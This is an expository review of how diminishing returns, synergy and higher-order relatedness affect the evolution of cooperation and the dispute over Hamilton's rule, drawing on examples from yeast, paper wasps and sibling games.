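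Some animals avoid much of the problem by coordinating. If all members take turns, with exactly one volunteering each time, the group always gets its alarm and each member bears only 1/n of the cost on average. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups and take turns on watch with little overlap. Non-breeding helpers do much of the watching, so a difference in roles may determine who volunteers. Arabian babblers also coordinate their watches, although group members differ little in how often they give the alarm.

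### Yeast that share sugar

The best-known laboratory example of diminishing returns is baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, growing on sucrose (table sugar). The yeast grows best on simpler sugars, and some cells secrete an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden studied this system in 2009. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on the experiment, a producing cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, and the rest diffuses away to other cells. Making invertase uses up resources, so a cell that makes none saves those resources and can live on its neighbours' sugar.

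Gore and colleagues made such non-producing strains and let them compete with producers. In most cases the two settled at a stable mixture. The linear game rules out such a mixture, but diminishing returns can explain it. Peña and colleagues note that growth in the experiment rose less than proportionally with glucose. The extra 1 per cent that a producer keeps therefore speeds up growth considerably when producers are rare and glucose is scarce, but adds little when producers are common and cells already have plenty.

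The experiment therefore supports the shape of the benefit curve and the coexistence that follows from it. It does not test kin selection, because a well-mixed competition between two strains does not compare groups that differ in relatedness. Putting a measured relatedness into the formula for z* would not reliably predict the outcome in clustered yeast either. One strain always helps and the other always defects, and pairwise relatedness is generally not enough to predict how such fixed strategies evolve when returns are nonlinear.

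Wild yeast strains also differ in whether they make invertase. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) combined experiments with a mathematical model and found that a population can do better with some non-producers than with producers alone. Like the clones in the game of five, a yeast population may gain nothing from every member helping. Non-producers also do not depend entirely on their neighbours, since they can take up sucrose directly and digest it inside the cell.

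### Wasps that help on several nests

Diminishing returns can also affect whom an animal helps. In the tropical paper wasp *Polistes canadensis*, many non-reproductive workers divide their time between their own nest and others nearby. An earlier radio-tagging study detected 56 per cent of the workers in a population at more than one nest. This is puzzling because a worker's relatedness to the brood is about 0.56 at home and can be as low as 0.19 on the other nests. At a relatedness of 0.19, Hamilton's rule favours helping on another nest only if the worker raises about three times as many extra young there as it would at home.

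Kennedy, Sumner and colleagues, in *Diminishing returns drive altruists to help extended family*, argue that selection might favour wasp workers that help less related young in a neighbouring nest if the home nest has workers to spare. In their model, a young wasp that receives an amount of help h, between 0 and 1, survives with probability 1 − (1 − h)^T. When T is above 1, each further unit of help raises survival by less. In their example, T = 4, the home nest has twice as many workers as a neighbouring nest with equally many young, and workers are half as related to the neighbours' young as to their own siblings.

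Before any workers leave, one more unit of help is worth about 4.4 times as much on the neighbouring nest as at home, which more than makes up for the halved relatedness. This ratio falls as workers move, and reaches two when 13.2 per cent of the home nest's work goes to the neighbours. Selection favours no further movement beyond that point. With the relatedness values from *P. canadensis* and everything else unchanged, the figure is just under 7 per cent.

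To test whether workers' value varies this way in nature, Kennedy and colleagues followed 91 nests in Panama for 56 days. The nests have no outer covering, so the researchers could look into each cell every five days and record whether it held an egg, a larva or a pupa. They counted the adults at night, when all the workers were at home. Their main analysis used 123,116 records of a cell changing state or staying the same, from 85 nests.

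They used these records to estimate how likely the young were to reach the next stage or die within five days, given the numbers of workers and brood. They then used these probabilities to calculate how long a cell takes on average to produce an adult, including the time lost when a larva dies and the cell has to start again. Dividing the number of brood by that time gives the nest's expected daily output of new adults. The marginal value of a worker is the increase in this output when the nest has one more worker.

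Nests with more workers per young raised their brood faster and lost fewer of them. An additional worker was most valuable on nests with many young and few workers to feed them, and less valuable as the workforce grew. This fits a long series of studies since Charles Michener's in 1964 in which output per head falls as insect colonies grow, although some species show no decline.

The field data are correlational, as Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge. Workers might abandon a nest because it is failing, which would make a shortage of workers look like the cause of low output. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by accounting for how many cells were empty, but they present their estimates as plausible ranges for a worker's effect. They also did not follow individual visitors to see whether the gain on each partner nest made up for the lower relatedness there. The observations show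 that the conditions for profitable visits may well exist, but not that wasps visit for this reason.

Kennedy and colleagues tested the role of relatedness more directly in simulations. Each colony had eight neighbours on a grid, and a random tenth of all colonies died and were replaced at every step. They introduced a gene for helping other colonies at a frequency of 5 per cent and followed it for 1,000 steps. The gene never spread when returns were linear, but when returns diminished it spread if new queens settled near their birthplace and workers directed their help to colonies headed by their queen's mother or daughter. It failed if workers helped neighbours indiscriminately or if queens dispersed across the whole grid.

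Kennedy and colleagues also examined two other explanations. One is that workers spread their effort to guard against the loss of a single nest, but in their model, selection favours this only in extremely small populations or when relatedness hardly falls from one nest to the next. The other is that colonies exchange workers for mutual benefit, even if they are unrelated. This breaks down because a colony does best by accepting visitors and sending none. They suggest testing their own explanation by changing the ratio of workers to brood on neighbouring nests and observing whether the wasps shift their effort to where it is needed.

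## Two relatives who gain extra by helping together, and the dispute over Hamilton's rule

Each helper's effort can also be worth more when others help. Two animals, for example, may together drive off a rival that neither could face alone. The smallest game with this synergy has two players. A helper loses c and gives its partner b, as in Hamilton's examples, and if both help, each also receives a bonus d.

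| | Partner helps | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | b − c + d | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

If d is smaller than c, a player gets more by defecting whatever its partner does. A negative d makes the bonus a penalty, which is a two-player version of diminishing returns. David Queller studied this kind of synergy in *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985), and biologists still disagree about how to account for it in Hamilton's rule.

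### Outright helpers and slight changes in helping

Suppose that a share p of the population always helps and the rest never do. A helper's partner then helps with probability r + (1 − r)p and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The expected payoffs are

- −c + (b + d)[r + (1 − r)p] for a helper,
- b(1 − r)p for a defector.

Helpers increase when the difference is positive:

−c + rb + d[r + (1 − r)p] > 0.

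This is Queller's rule for the simple case in which genes fully determine behaviour. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a helper meets another helper, the only case in which it earns the bonus. Alan Grafen used similar reasoning in 1979 for the hawk–dove game, in which two contestants either fight or give way. He counted each player's own payoff and used relatedness to work out whom it was likely to meet.

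Now suppose instead that everyone helps with the same probability z, and that mutants help slightly more. A player that switches to helping beside a defector loses c and gives b. Beside a helper, it also creates the bonus for both of them, so it loses c − d and gives b + d. With competition across the whole population, the inclusive gains are

- f_0 = −c + rb,
- f_1 = −c + rb + (1 + r)d.

The average, (1 − z)f_0 + zf_1, gives the condition

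−c + rb + (1 + r)dz > 0.

When c = 1, b = 1.5 and r = 1/2, selection eliminates helping without the bonus, because rb = 0.75 is less than c. Now suppose the bonus is d = 0.3. If individuals either always help or never help, helpers increase when they make up more than 67 per cent of the population. If individuals differ only slightly in how often they help, selection favours more helping once z exceeds 0.56. Both models are bistable, but a population in which 60 per cent of acts are helpful moves towards all-defect in the first model and towards all-help in the second.

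### Why the thresholds differ

A single formula connects the two conditions. Let a rare mutant help with probability z + δ in a population that helps with probability z, where δ can be of any size. With probability r the mutant's partner carries the same mutation. The mutant's payoff then exceeds the usual payoff by δ times

−c + rb + d[(1 + r)z + rδ].

The term rδ arises when both partners depart from the usual behaviour at once. It is negligible for a slight change, leaving (1 + r)dz in the condition. An outright helper among defectors has z = 0 and δ = 1, so the bracket equals r, as in Queller's rule at p = 0. An outright defector among helpers has z = 1 and δ = −1, so the bracket equals 1, as in Queller's rule at p = 1.

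When helping is rare, two related outright helpers earn the bonus every time they meet. Two relatives that each help one time in a hundred help together only one time in ten thousand, so the bonus hardly affects them. When helping is common, two relatives that each defect one time in a hundred mostly do so on different occasions, so each misses the bonus about two times in a hundred. Two outright defectors always defect on the same occasion, so their two defections lose each of them only one bonus. The bonus therefore counts for less with slight changes in the chance of helping than with outright types when the frequency of helping is below one half, and for more when it is above. Both thresholds in the example lie above one half, so the one for slight changes is lower.

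The size of the mutation can determine whether helping gets started. If the bonus is 0.6, individuals that always help increase at every frequency, while slight increases in helping succeed only where z is already above 0.28. Mutants that help less than about 83 per cent of the time cannot invade a population of defectors, but mutants that always help can.

### Cost and benefit by regression

Whether this game breaks Hamilton's rule depends on how one defines cost and benefit. Theorists who regard the rule as completely general usually define them by regression, starting from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Each individual has a score x, which is 1 if it carries the helping gene and 0 otherwise, and a number of offspring w. If offspring inherit their parent's score, the change in the gene's frequency times the mean number of offspring equals the covariance of w and x. This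 is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any population.

The next step is to fit a straight-line model to everyone's number of offspring:

w = constant − Cx + By + error,

where y is the partner's score. Least-squares fitting, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with x. The errors therefore drop out of the covariance, and what remains is

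(rB − C) × the variance of x,

with r equal to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The gene becomes more common exactly when rB exceeds C. No assumption about how helping really affects offspring has entered the argument, so this version of the rule cannot give the wrong direction.

However, C and B are no longer fixed properties of the behaviour. In the synergy game with outright helpers, the fitted line has no separate term for the bonus, so the bonus is split between the two coefficients: C = c − sd and B = b + sd, where s = [r + (1 − r)p]/(1 + r). In the example with d = 0.3, the cost is 0.9 − 0.1p and the benefit is 1.6 + 0.1p. Both change as helpers spread, even though the game itself does not, and both would also change if relatedness did.

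### Cost and benefit by switching

The other definition, known as the counterfactual method, takes cost and benefit from the effects of one individual's switch, −d_k and e_k. Averaged over the whole population, the cost in the synergy game is c − pd and the benefit is b + pd, so Hamilton's rule becomes −c + rb + (1 + r)dp > 0. This condition is correct for slight changes in behaviour, but it can fail when applied, as here, to outright helpers and non-helpers.

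| Share of helpers | Cost, benefit by regression | r × benefit − cost | Cost, benefit by switching | r × benefit − cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89, 1.61 | −0.085 | 0.97, 1.53 | −0.205 |
| 50% | 0.85, 1.65 | −0.025 | 0.85, 1.65 | −0.025 |
| 60% | 0.84, 1.66 | −0.010 | 0.82, 1.68 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.81, 1.69 | 0.035 | 0.73, 1.77 | 0.155 |

At 60 per cent helpers, the switching costs and benefits point to an increase in helping, but helpers in fact decline.

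van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, examined when such failures occur. In earlier work with Benjamin Allen and others, he had identified a condition that rules them out, "generalized equal gains from switching". It requires that the effects of one individual's switch, on itself and on others, do not depend on what anyone else is doing. In the two-player game this means d = 0, and in larger groups it means that neither d_k nor e_k varies with k. The linear public goods game meets the condition.

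If d is positive, a population violates Hamilton's rule only temporarily. The rule fails when between 56 and 67 per cent of the population are helpers, but selection then reduces helping until the share falls below that range. If d is negative, a population can settle at a share of helpers where the rule fails. In one of van Veelen's examples, a lone helper loses 0.1 and gives its partner 2.9, but a helper whose partner also helps loses 1.9 and gives only 1.1. If relatedness is 1/4, Queller's rule puts the stable share of helpers at 13 per cent. At that share, the average cost of switching to helping is 0.33 and the average benefit is 2.67. A quarter of the benefit is twice the cost, so Hamilton's rule predicts that helpers will increase, but they do not. Van Veelen found the same in larger groups where the benefit grows with the square root of the share of helpers.

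These results affect how one can test the rule in nature. Andrew Bourke's 2014 survey covered twelve explicit tests. All twelve estimated cost and benefit with a straight-line model, and four reported violations. If relatedness is measured from the helping behaviour itself, regression makes a violation impossible. Van Veelen suspects that the apparent violations arose largely because researchers measured relatedness another way, such as from gene sequences, and had small samples. A test that the rule could fail would have to use switching costs and benefits and allow for nonlinear effects. It would also need a population with distinct helpers and defectors, preferably one in which they coexist.

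The two definitions differ for distinct types but agree when individuals differ only slightly. Near a common level of helping z, a straight line describes the payoffs almost perfectly, and its slopes are the switching values, a cost of c − dz and a benefit of b + dz. Much of the theory of kin selection assumes such small differences, so the choice of definition does not change the prediction for a trait that evolves in small steps.

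### How general is the rule?

The dispute became heated in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality*, which stated that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". They argued that inclusive fitness calculations work only under restrictive assumptions, such as weak selection and effects that add up across pairs of individuals, and that ordinary models of natural selection make them unnecessary. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply in 2011 maintaining that inclusive fitness "is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

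Whether Hamilton's rule, rb > c, always holds depends on how b and c are defined. If they are fixed numbers that describe a behaviour, the rule is correct only for additive effects. If they are regression coefficients, it never fails. Nowak, Wilson, Allen and Alex McAvoy objected to the regression version in their 2017 paper *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions and cannot be tested empirically*. The regression can be fitted only once we know how many offspring everyone had, and by then we also know whether the gene has spread.

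Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild had set out the case for regression in *The genetical theory of kin selection* (2011). They argued that natural selection is itself a statistical process, which changes gene frequencies according to the average effects of genes, and they compared nature to a statistician who fits those effects by least squares. They did not present regression as a way of drawing inferences from samples, and François Rousset likewise stressed in 2015 that he was considering neither data nor inferences. On this view, a cost that changes with the population is not a defect, because a gene's average effect does depend on which other genes are present. The regression version also separates a helper's effect on itself from its effect on relatives, however complicated the interaction, and keeps a form that is easy to compare across very different species.

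The weakness shows when someone uses the estimates to predict. Suppose a biologist studies the example population at 90 per cent helpers and measures a cost of 0.81 and a benefit of 1.69. Relatedness is 1/2, so the rule correctly accounts for the spread of helping. If the biologist applies those numbers to a similar population with 50 per cent helpers, they will again predict an increase, but helpers there will decline. Estimates of c, b and d would have given the right prediction for both populations.

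### Nested rules

van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, accepts that the regression version always gives the right direction, but denies that this is a reason to prefer it. The algebra works for any fitted model that contains a constant and a linear term for the individual's own score. Each such model yields a rule, and every one of these rules is equally infallible. Three of them form a series:

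- With only the individual's own score, the gene spreads if its fitted cost is negative.
- Adding the partner's score gives Hamilton's rule, rb > c.
- Adding the product of the two scores gives r_01 b_01 + r_11 b_11 > c, which is Queller's rule.

In the last of these, r_01 is ordinary relatedness and b_01 is the ordinary benefit. The bonus, here called d, is b_11, and r_11 = r + (1 − r)p. Further terms can represent more complicated effects, each with its own measure of genetic association. When the extra coefficients are zero, a longer rule reduces to a shorter one.

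Van Veelen argues mainly by analogy. One could describe every social behaviour with the shortest rule, which leaves out the partner's score. At 90 per cent helpers in the example, this would give helping a fitted cost of −0.035, as if it benefited the helper itself. The rule would predict the right direction of selection but explain it wrongly, because the gain comes from having helpful relatives. Biologists therefore include the partner's score, and van Veelen argues that they should include the bonus for the same reason whenever there is one. If supposedly constant costs and benefits change with the make-up of the population, that is a sign that a term is missing.

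He illustrated the problem with simulated data on a trait that affects only its carrier. There were 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1, and the expected number of offspring rose with the square of the trait value, with no linear effect. Fitting a straight line gave a linear effect of 0.984. The corresponding version of Price's equation still balanced exactly, which shows that an equation can be correct for every data set and yet contain a coefficient that does not correspond to anything in the process that generated the data. Fitting a curve gave estimates of 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared effect, both close to the true values. Fitting a curve to linear data made little difference, because the unnecessary coefficient came out close to zero.

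The journal *eLife* published three anonymous reviews with the first version of van Veelen's paper. One reviewer welcomed it as a possible step towards reconciliation but doubted that field biologists could estimate so many coefficients, noting that even the standard rule is usually tested indirectly, by comparing species or populations that differ in relatedness. Another largely agreed with the paper but thought it blurred the distinction between using regression to describe a population, as its defenders do, and using it to discuss causes or make predictions. Only the second use needs statistical justification, and talking of "cost" and "benefit" can lead defenders from the first use to the second.

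The third reviewer rejected the paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and that nonlinear terms cannot improve it, because dividing the covariance of fitness and genes by the genetic variance gives a slope without assuming linearity. Van Veelen replied that he had said throughout that the standard rule is exact, and that his generalisation concerns which models one may fit. The reviewer who had asked for the distinction between description and inference agreed with him on this point. The third reviewer did not comment on the revised version.

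The reply convincingly shows that exactness cannot single out the two-term rule if an unlimited number of other rules are exact too. The two-term rule can still be useful, since average effects are enough for someone who only wants to know which way selection is acting now. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, points out that neither the longer rules nor the shorter ones predict the outcome of selection when applied to data, because the user must supply that outcome in advance. The longer rules have the advantage that their coefficients can describe the interaction. Allen's example is help that is most valuable at an intermediate level, for which the slope of a straight line reveals little. In a model where the payoffs are known from the start, however, Queller's rule does predict the outcome, as it did in finding the threshold of 67 per cent.

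### Who gets the credit for joint offspring?

Synergy also motivates Fromhage and Jennions's proposal for folk inclusive fitness, made in *The strategic reference gene* (2019) and later work with colleagues. They argue that ordinary inclusive fitness fails when an outcome depends on both partners. Their measure includes even the offspring an individual has because others helped it. They want it to explain why whole organisms seem designed for a purpose, so they take the standpoint of a gene whose interests match those of most of the genome.

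Fromhage and Jennions give the example of a species that breeds only in pairs, where one member can have two offspring only if the other helps. The member that chooses first can either help, which yields 2r through its partner's offspring, or reproduce. If we exclude all offspring that depend on help, reproducing counts for nothing, so the animal should help. They rightly regard this as absurd. In another example, a parent who can save only one of two drowning children prefers the one it raised without help, because the other does not count.

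Wild and West reply that ordinary inclusive fitness gives neither answer. In the breeding pair, they start from the average animal, which helps with some probability and has the corresponding number of offspring. An animal that helps slightly more often loses offspring at a rate of 2 and gives its partner offspring at the same rate. The effect on inclusive fitness is −2 + 2r, which is negative unless the partners are clones, so the animal should reproduce. The drowning children are of equal value because both exist before the parent chooses. Hamilton's wording makes the misreading easy, however, because he wrote of removing "all components which can be considered as owing to the individual's social environment".

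Fromhage and Jennions suggested that double counting hardly matters if the gene rarely affects behaviour. Wild and West disagree, because a gene that is rare in the population may still be common among an individual's neighbours. If each carrier acts on the gene only one time in a hundred, the help it gives and the help it receives from relatives with the same gene both fall to a hundredth. The error from double counting shrinks in proportion to the effect being measured, so the folk measure still needs correcting.

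The two sides also disagree about whether the folk measure requires weak selection. Fromhage and colleagues say it does not, but Wild and West find the assumption in a 2021 model that Fromhage co-wrote. That model treats every group as if it had the average composition of the population, an approximation that only weak selection justifies. If Wild and West are right, the folk measure is no more general than the traditional one, and it seems most useful as a reminder that an organism's own offspring still matter when others help to raise them.

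For synergy, Wild and West offer a simple way to divide the credit. They analysed the two-player game in a population with limited mixing, where m = 1 means complete mixing and values near 0 mean almost none. Under weak selection, helpers are more common than defectors in the long run if

−(c − d/2 + K) + r(b + d/2 − K) > 0, where K = (1 − m)(b − c + d)/2.

Each partner gets credit for half of the bonus. This agrees with both conditions derived earlier, which give the bonus a weight of (1 + r)/2 when half of all acts are helpful. In termites, the same division credits half the benefit of each worker's help to that worker and half to the queen. A queen with a million workers receives a million of these half shares, which explains why selection can favour being a queen.

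The quantity K represents competition. When individuals mix little, the extra offspring that a pair produces compete with one another, so both partners lose part of their gain. In Wild and West's simulations, less mixing hindered helping even though it raises relatedness. The formula shows how this can happen. With complete mixing and unrelated partners, the left-hand side is d/2 − c, so a bonus of more than twice the cost favours helping. With no mixing and r = 1, the terms cancel and the advantage is zero, however large the bonus.

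### Full siblings with two copies of each gene

The models described so far give each individual one copy of each gene. Most animals have two, and a single copy of a variant may be enough to produce a behaviour or may have no effect. Garay, Varga and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, asked whether this matters. In their model, animals mate at random and monogamously, and every pair has the same number of young. The young play a two-player game with their siblings, and each one's average payoff is its chance of surviving. One gene with two variants determines who helps. Animals with one copy of each variant always help if helping is dominant, never help if it is recessive, and help half the time if inheritance is intermediate.

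Without a bonus or penalty, the result is Hamilton's rule for full siblings: helping takes over if b exceeds 2c, and defection takes over if it does not, whichever variant is dominant. With a bonus or penalty, the outcome also depends on inheritance. Rewritten in terms of b, c and d, the conditions that Garay and colleagues derived all depend on the sign of −c + b/2 + vd, where the weight v depends on how the gene works. All-defect is stable if this expression is negative when v is the weight for rare helping, and all-help is stable if it is positive when v is the weight for common helping.

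| Inheritance of helping | Weight v when helping is rare | Weight v when helping is common |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Intermediate | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Recessive | 1/4 | 1 |

Most of the table follows from the formula for mutants of any size. A new variant is rare at first, so nearly all its carriers have just one copy. If helping is dominant, these carriers always help, so δ = 1 and the weight rδ is 1/2. If inheritance is intermediate, they help half the time, and the weight is 1/4. The slight-change model gives a weight of 0 when helping is rare and 3/2 when it is common, so the weights for real genes with sizeable effects fall between these extremes.

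These differences can determine whether a population of helpers is stable. With c = 1, b = 1.5 and a bonus of 0.22, the expression equals 0.025 if helping is dominant, so the population is stable. If helping is recessive, the expression equals −0.03 and defectors can invade, even though siblings have the same relatedness and payoffs in both cases.

A penalty for joint help can produce a stable mixture of helpers and defectors. In one example, a sibling survives with probability 0.4 if both help and 0.2 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper survives with probability 0.1 and the defector with probability 0.8. When helping is recessive, about 25 per cent of the population helps at equilibrium, whereas Queller's rule for individuals with one gene copy would give a third. The pair's combined chance of survival is highest when only one sibling helps. Garay and colleagues found that a population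 made up entirely of helpers is never stable in games with this property.

Selection may eliminate helping even when two siblings survive best by both helping. Garay and colleagues write that they have no intuitive explanation for this, but Hamilton's rule may provide one. A sibling's survival has the same weight as one's own in the pair's combined payoff, but only half that weight under selection. Without a bonus, helping therefore raises the combined payoff but selection acts against it when the benefit is between c and 2c.

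Their simulations also show that a helping gene can decline before it takes over. With b = 0.6, c = 0.1 and recessive helping, Hamilton's rule correctly predicts that helping will win. But if nearly everyone starts with one copy of each variant, the helping variant first becomes rarer, because nearly all families have the same mixture of young and helpers are no more likely than defectors to have helpful siblings. Relatedness, measured as how much more often helpers meet helpers than defectors do, is then close to zero, even though the pedigree value is 1/2. Once the next generation of parents has produced families that differ, helpers meet helpers more often and the variant begins to spread.

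## Three relatives: when pairwise relatedness does not settle the outcome

With two players, relatedness and the share of helpers in the population determine how often helpers meet. With three, that frequency also depends on whether a helper's relatives tend to appear in its group together or one at a time.

### The three brothers' problem

Eshel and Motro's *The three brothers' problem* (1988) also covers larger families, in which any of several brothers can save the one in danger. The first part deals with emergencies, in which all potential helpers must decide at once. Suppose Hamilton's rule holds for a single helper, so that rv > ε, where v is the value of the rescue and ε is its cost. Then the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can beat, is usually to help with some probability between 0 and 1. This probability falls as the number of potential helpers grows but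 stays above zero.

With N potential helpers instead of two, the stable probability of helping becomes 1 − (ε/(rv))^(1/(N−1)). For r = 1/2 and ε = v/4, it falls from 50 per cent with two potential helpers to 29 per cent with three and 16 per cent with five. The chance that nobody helps rises from 25 to 35 to 42 per cent.

In its second part, *The three brothers' problem* lets the helpers wait and watch one another. Each can delay in case another helps first, but the brother in need may die in the meantime. Here too the stable strategy is usually mixed, with a positive probability of helping.

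The formula for the stable probability assumes that all brothers help with nearly the same probability. Suppose instead that a rare gene makes its carriers always help, and that each member of a group of three is equally likely to be the one in danger. A carrier in danger survives if at least one of the other two is also a carrier. Each of them is a carrier with probability r, but 2r counts the cases in which both are carriers twice. If t is the probability that both are, the chance of rescue is 2r − t. Since a carrier is a potential helper twice as often as it is in danger, the gene spreads if

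(r − t/2)v > ε.

Suppose each individual has one copy of the gene, inherited from either parent at random. A carrier's two brothers then inherit the gene independently, so r = 1/2 and t = 1/4, and the gene spreads if the cost is below 0.375v. If instead half the groups consist of three clones and half of three strangers, pairwise relatedness is still 1/2, but t is also 1/2, and the gene spreads only if the cost is below 0.25v. At a cost of 0.3v, the gene therefore spreads among the brothers but not in the mixture. The probability t is the simplest case of higher-order relatedness, the probability that three or more group members share a gene by descent.

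### The same relatedness with opposite outcomes

The difference can be larger when helpers need one another to succeed. For example, in a group of three, a helper might get 2 if enough members help and −1 if too few do, while a defector always gets 0. A helper that succeeds with probability s gets 3s − 1 on average, so a rare helping gene spreads only if its carriers succeed more than a third of the time.

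Two populations can both have a pairwise relatedness of 0.25 but differ in how often a helper's two co-players are both kin. "Kin" here means individuals who share the gene by descent, so a rare helper's kin also help and strangers do not. In the first population, each group consists entirely of kin or entirely of strangers, so both co-players are kin with probability 0.25. In the second, each co-player is kin with probability 0.25 independently of the other, so both are kin with probability 0.0625.

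| | All kin or all strangers | Kinship spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three kin | 25% | 6.25% |
| Groups of two kin and a stranger | 0% | 56.25% |
| Groups of three strangers | 75% | 37.5% |
| If two helpers suffice: success, payoff | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.4375, 0.31 |
| If all three must help: success, payoff | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.0625, −0.81 |

When two helpers suffice, helping invades only the second population. In the first population, a helper with one relative in its group always has two, and the second relative adds nothing to its chance of success. When all three must help, helping invades neither population, but helpers do better in the first than in the second. If the benefit of success were 4 instead of 2, a helper would need to succeed only a fifth of the time, and helping would invade the first population but not the second.

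These two populations are artificial. Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm's (2022) *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* models several ways groups might form. In one, every current member attracts its own kin with equal strength while the group as a whole attracts strangers. If the attraction to strangers is set so that pairwise relatedness is 0.25 in a group of three, all three members are kin with probability 0.10. A rare helper that needs one partner then succeeds 40 per cent of the time, which is enough to invade.

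Van Veelen argued in general terms in 2009 that pairwise relatedness is not enough to settle the outcome. A group of three can contain zero, one, two or three helpers. The frequencies of these four kinds of group add up to one, so three of them can vary freely. The share of helpers p and pairwise relatedness r place only two constraints on these three frequencies, so one can still vary. In groups of two, only two frequencies can vary freely, and p and r determine both.

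He illustrated this with a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together. If all three players help, each gets 1. Otherwise helpers get −1 and defectors get 0. Helpers increase if a helper has two helping co-players more than half the time. Suppose that half the population helps and r is zero, meaning that helpers and defectors have the same average number of helping co-players. This fits a population in which a quarter of the groups contain three helpers and the rest contain one. Half of all helpers are then in successful groups, so helpers and defectors do equally well. It also fits a population in which three quarters of the groups contain two helpers and the rest contain none, so that every helper gets −1.

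### From families to payoffs

Ohtsuki (2014), in *Evolutionary dynamics of n-player games played by relatives*, showed how to predict selection on outright helpers and defectors in a group of any size. He assumed a very large population of individuals with one gene copy each, which reproduce clonally in proportion to their payoffs. The calculation, as Kristensen and colleagues restate it, has four steps:

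1. Find how often groups divide into families of each possible combination of sizes. Members of a family have the same gene by descent.
2. From this, calculate θ_(l→m), the probability that l members drawn from a group belong to exactly m families.
3. Calculate ρ_l, the probability that l members drawn from a group all help. Each family helps with probability p, so ρ_l is the sum of θ_(l→m)p^m over m.
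4. Use these probabilities to find how many helpers each type meets, and compare the average payoffs.

In the last step, the probability that a helper has exactly k helping co-players is

Σ (−1)^(l−k) C(l, k) C(n−1, l) ρ_(l+1)/ρ_1, with the sum running from l = k to n − 1.

The alternating signs correct for counting the same helpers several times, as subtracting t did for the brothers. For a defector, (ρ_l − ρ_(l+1))/(1 − ρ_1) replaces ρ_(l+1)/ρ_1.

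In a group of three, the only associations needed are r and t:

- ρ_2 = rp + (1 − r)p²,
- ρ_3 = tp + 3(r − t)p² + (1 − 3r + 2t)p³.

When two helpers suffice, helping dominates in the example population with spread-out kinship. In the example population of all-kin and all-stranger groups, helping increases only once helpers make up more than about 6 per cent of the population. When all three must help, both populations are bistable, with thresholds of 38 per cent helpers in the first and 33 per cent in the second.

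The outcome depends on fewer associations in some games than in others. Ohtsuki classified games by degree. If k is the number of co-players who help, a game's degree is the highest power of k in its payoff formulas. The three games in the table differ only in the payoff to a helper with one helping co-player. In all three, a lone helper gets −1 and a helper with two helping co-players gets 2.

| Game | Helper's payoff | Rare helper: all kin or all strangers | Rare helper: kinship spread out |
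|---|---|---|---|
| Each helping co-player adds 1.5 | −1 + 1.5k | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Two helpers suffice | −1 + 3k − 3k(k−1)/2 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| All three must help | −1 + 3k(k−1)/2 | −0.25 | −0.81 |

Pairwise relatedness is enough for the first game, which has degree one, because the average of k depends only on how often a helper meets another helper. The other two games have degree two and include the term k(k−1)/2, the number of pairs of co-players that both help. Its average for a helper depends on how often all three members help, so t is also needed for these games. The term is subtracted when two helpers suffice and added when all three must help, which is why the more successful population differs between the two games.

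In general, predicting the outcome of a game of degree m requires the associations among up to m + 1 group members. Pairwise associations are therefore enough for a linear public goods game, however large the group, and a game whose payoffs contain k² but no higher power requires associations among at most three members. The degree can be as high as n − 1, in which case the prediction requires associations among all n members. Two-player games never exceed degree one, so Queller's rule could describe synergy between two relatives with r alone.

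The full calculation becomes laborious as groups get larger. A group of three can divide into families in three ways, a group of four in five ways and a group of ten in 42. Kristensen and colleagues wrote a program that converts the family frequencies into associations and stored the results for groups of up to 24.

### Why pairs suffice for small changes in helping

Higher-order relatedness matters because several relatives can change their behaviour at once. Suppose that everyone helps with probability z and a rare mutant helps with probability z + δ. When two helpers suffice, the mutant's average payoff is

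(z + δ)[−1 + 6(z + rδ) − 3(z² + 2rzδ + tδ²)].

The triple probability t appears only with δ², which is negligible for a slight change in helping, as in the two-player game. What remains is the gain function

G(z) = −1 + 6z − 3z² + 6rz(1 − z),

which contains only pairwise relatedness. With r = 0.25, selection favours slightly more helping once z exceeds about 0.15, in both example populations. Scaled relatedness κ replaces r if relatives also compete locally.

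The two populations differ again when mutations are larger. At z = 0, a mutant can invade only if −1 + 6rδ − 3tδ² is positive. With spread-out kinship, mutants that help more than 73 per cent of the time can invade, but in the population of all-kin and all-stranger groups, no mutant can.

Pairwise relatedness can be insufficient even when the game has only a small effect on fitness. If every payoff in the example were a thousandth of its size, outright helpers would invade more slowly, but still in only one of the two populations. Weak selection removes the need for higher-order relatedness only when "weak" means that types differ slightly in behaviour.

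In the three-player stag hunt, pairwise relatedness r is the only measure of relatedness needed to tell whether selection favours a slight increase in helping, although van Veelen argued otherwise in an appendix. He derived the effect of such an increase from the probabilities that a mutant has zero, one or two mutant co-players, and took these as free to vary while r stayed the same. They can vary, but in his formula they combine into r, and the effect is −1 + z²(2 + 4r). Selection therefore favours more helping when z exceeds 1/√(2 + 4r), or about 0.58 for r = 0.25, however relatives are distributed among groups. This agrees with the gain function that Peña and colleagues' method gives for the same game.

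### Collective relatedness

*Nonlinear social evolution and the emergence of collective action* (Allen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to populations with any fixed spatial, family or mating structure. Hamilton's rule attributes each effect to an individual actor. When an effect arises only if several individuals act together, the paper instead attributes it to the whole set of them, called a collective.

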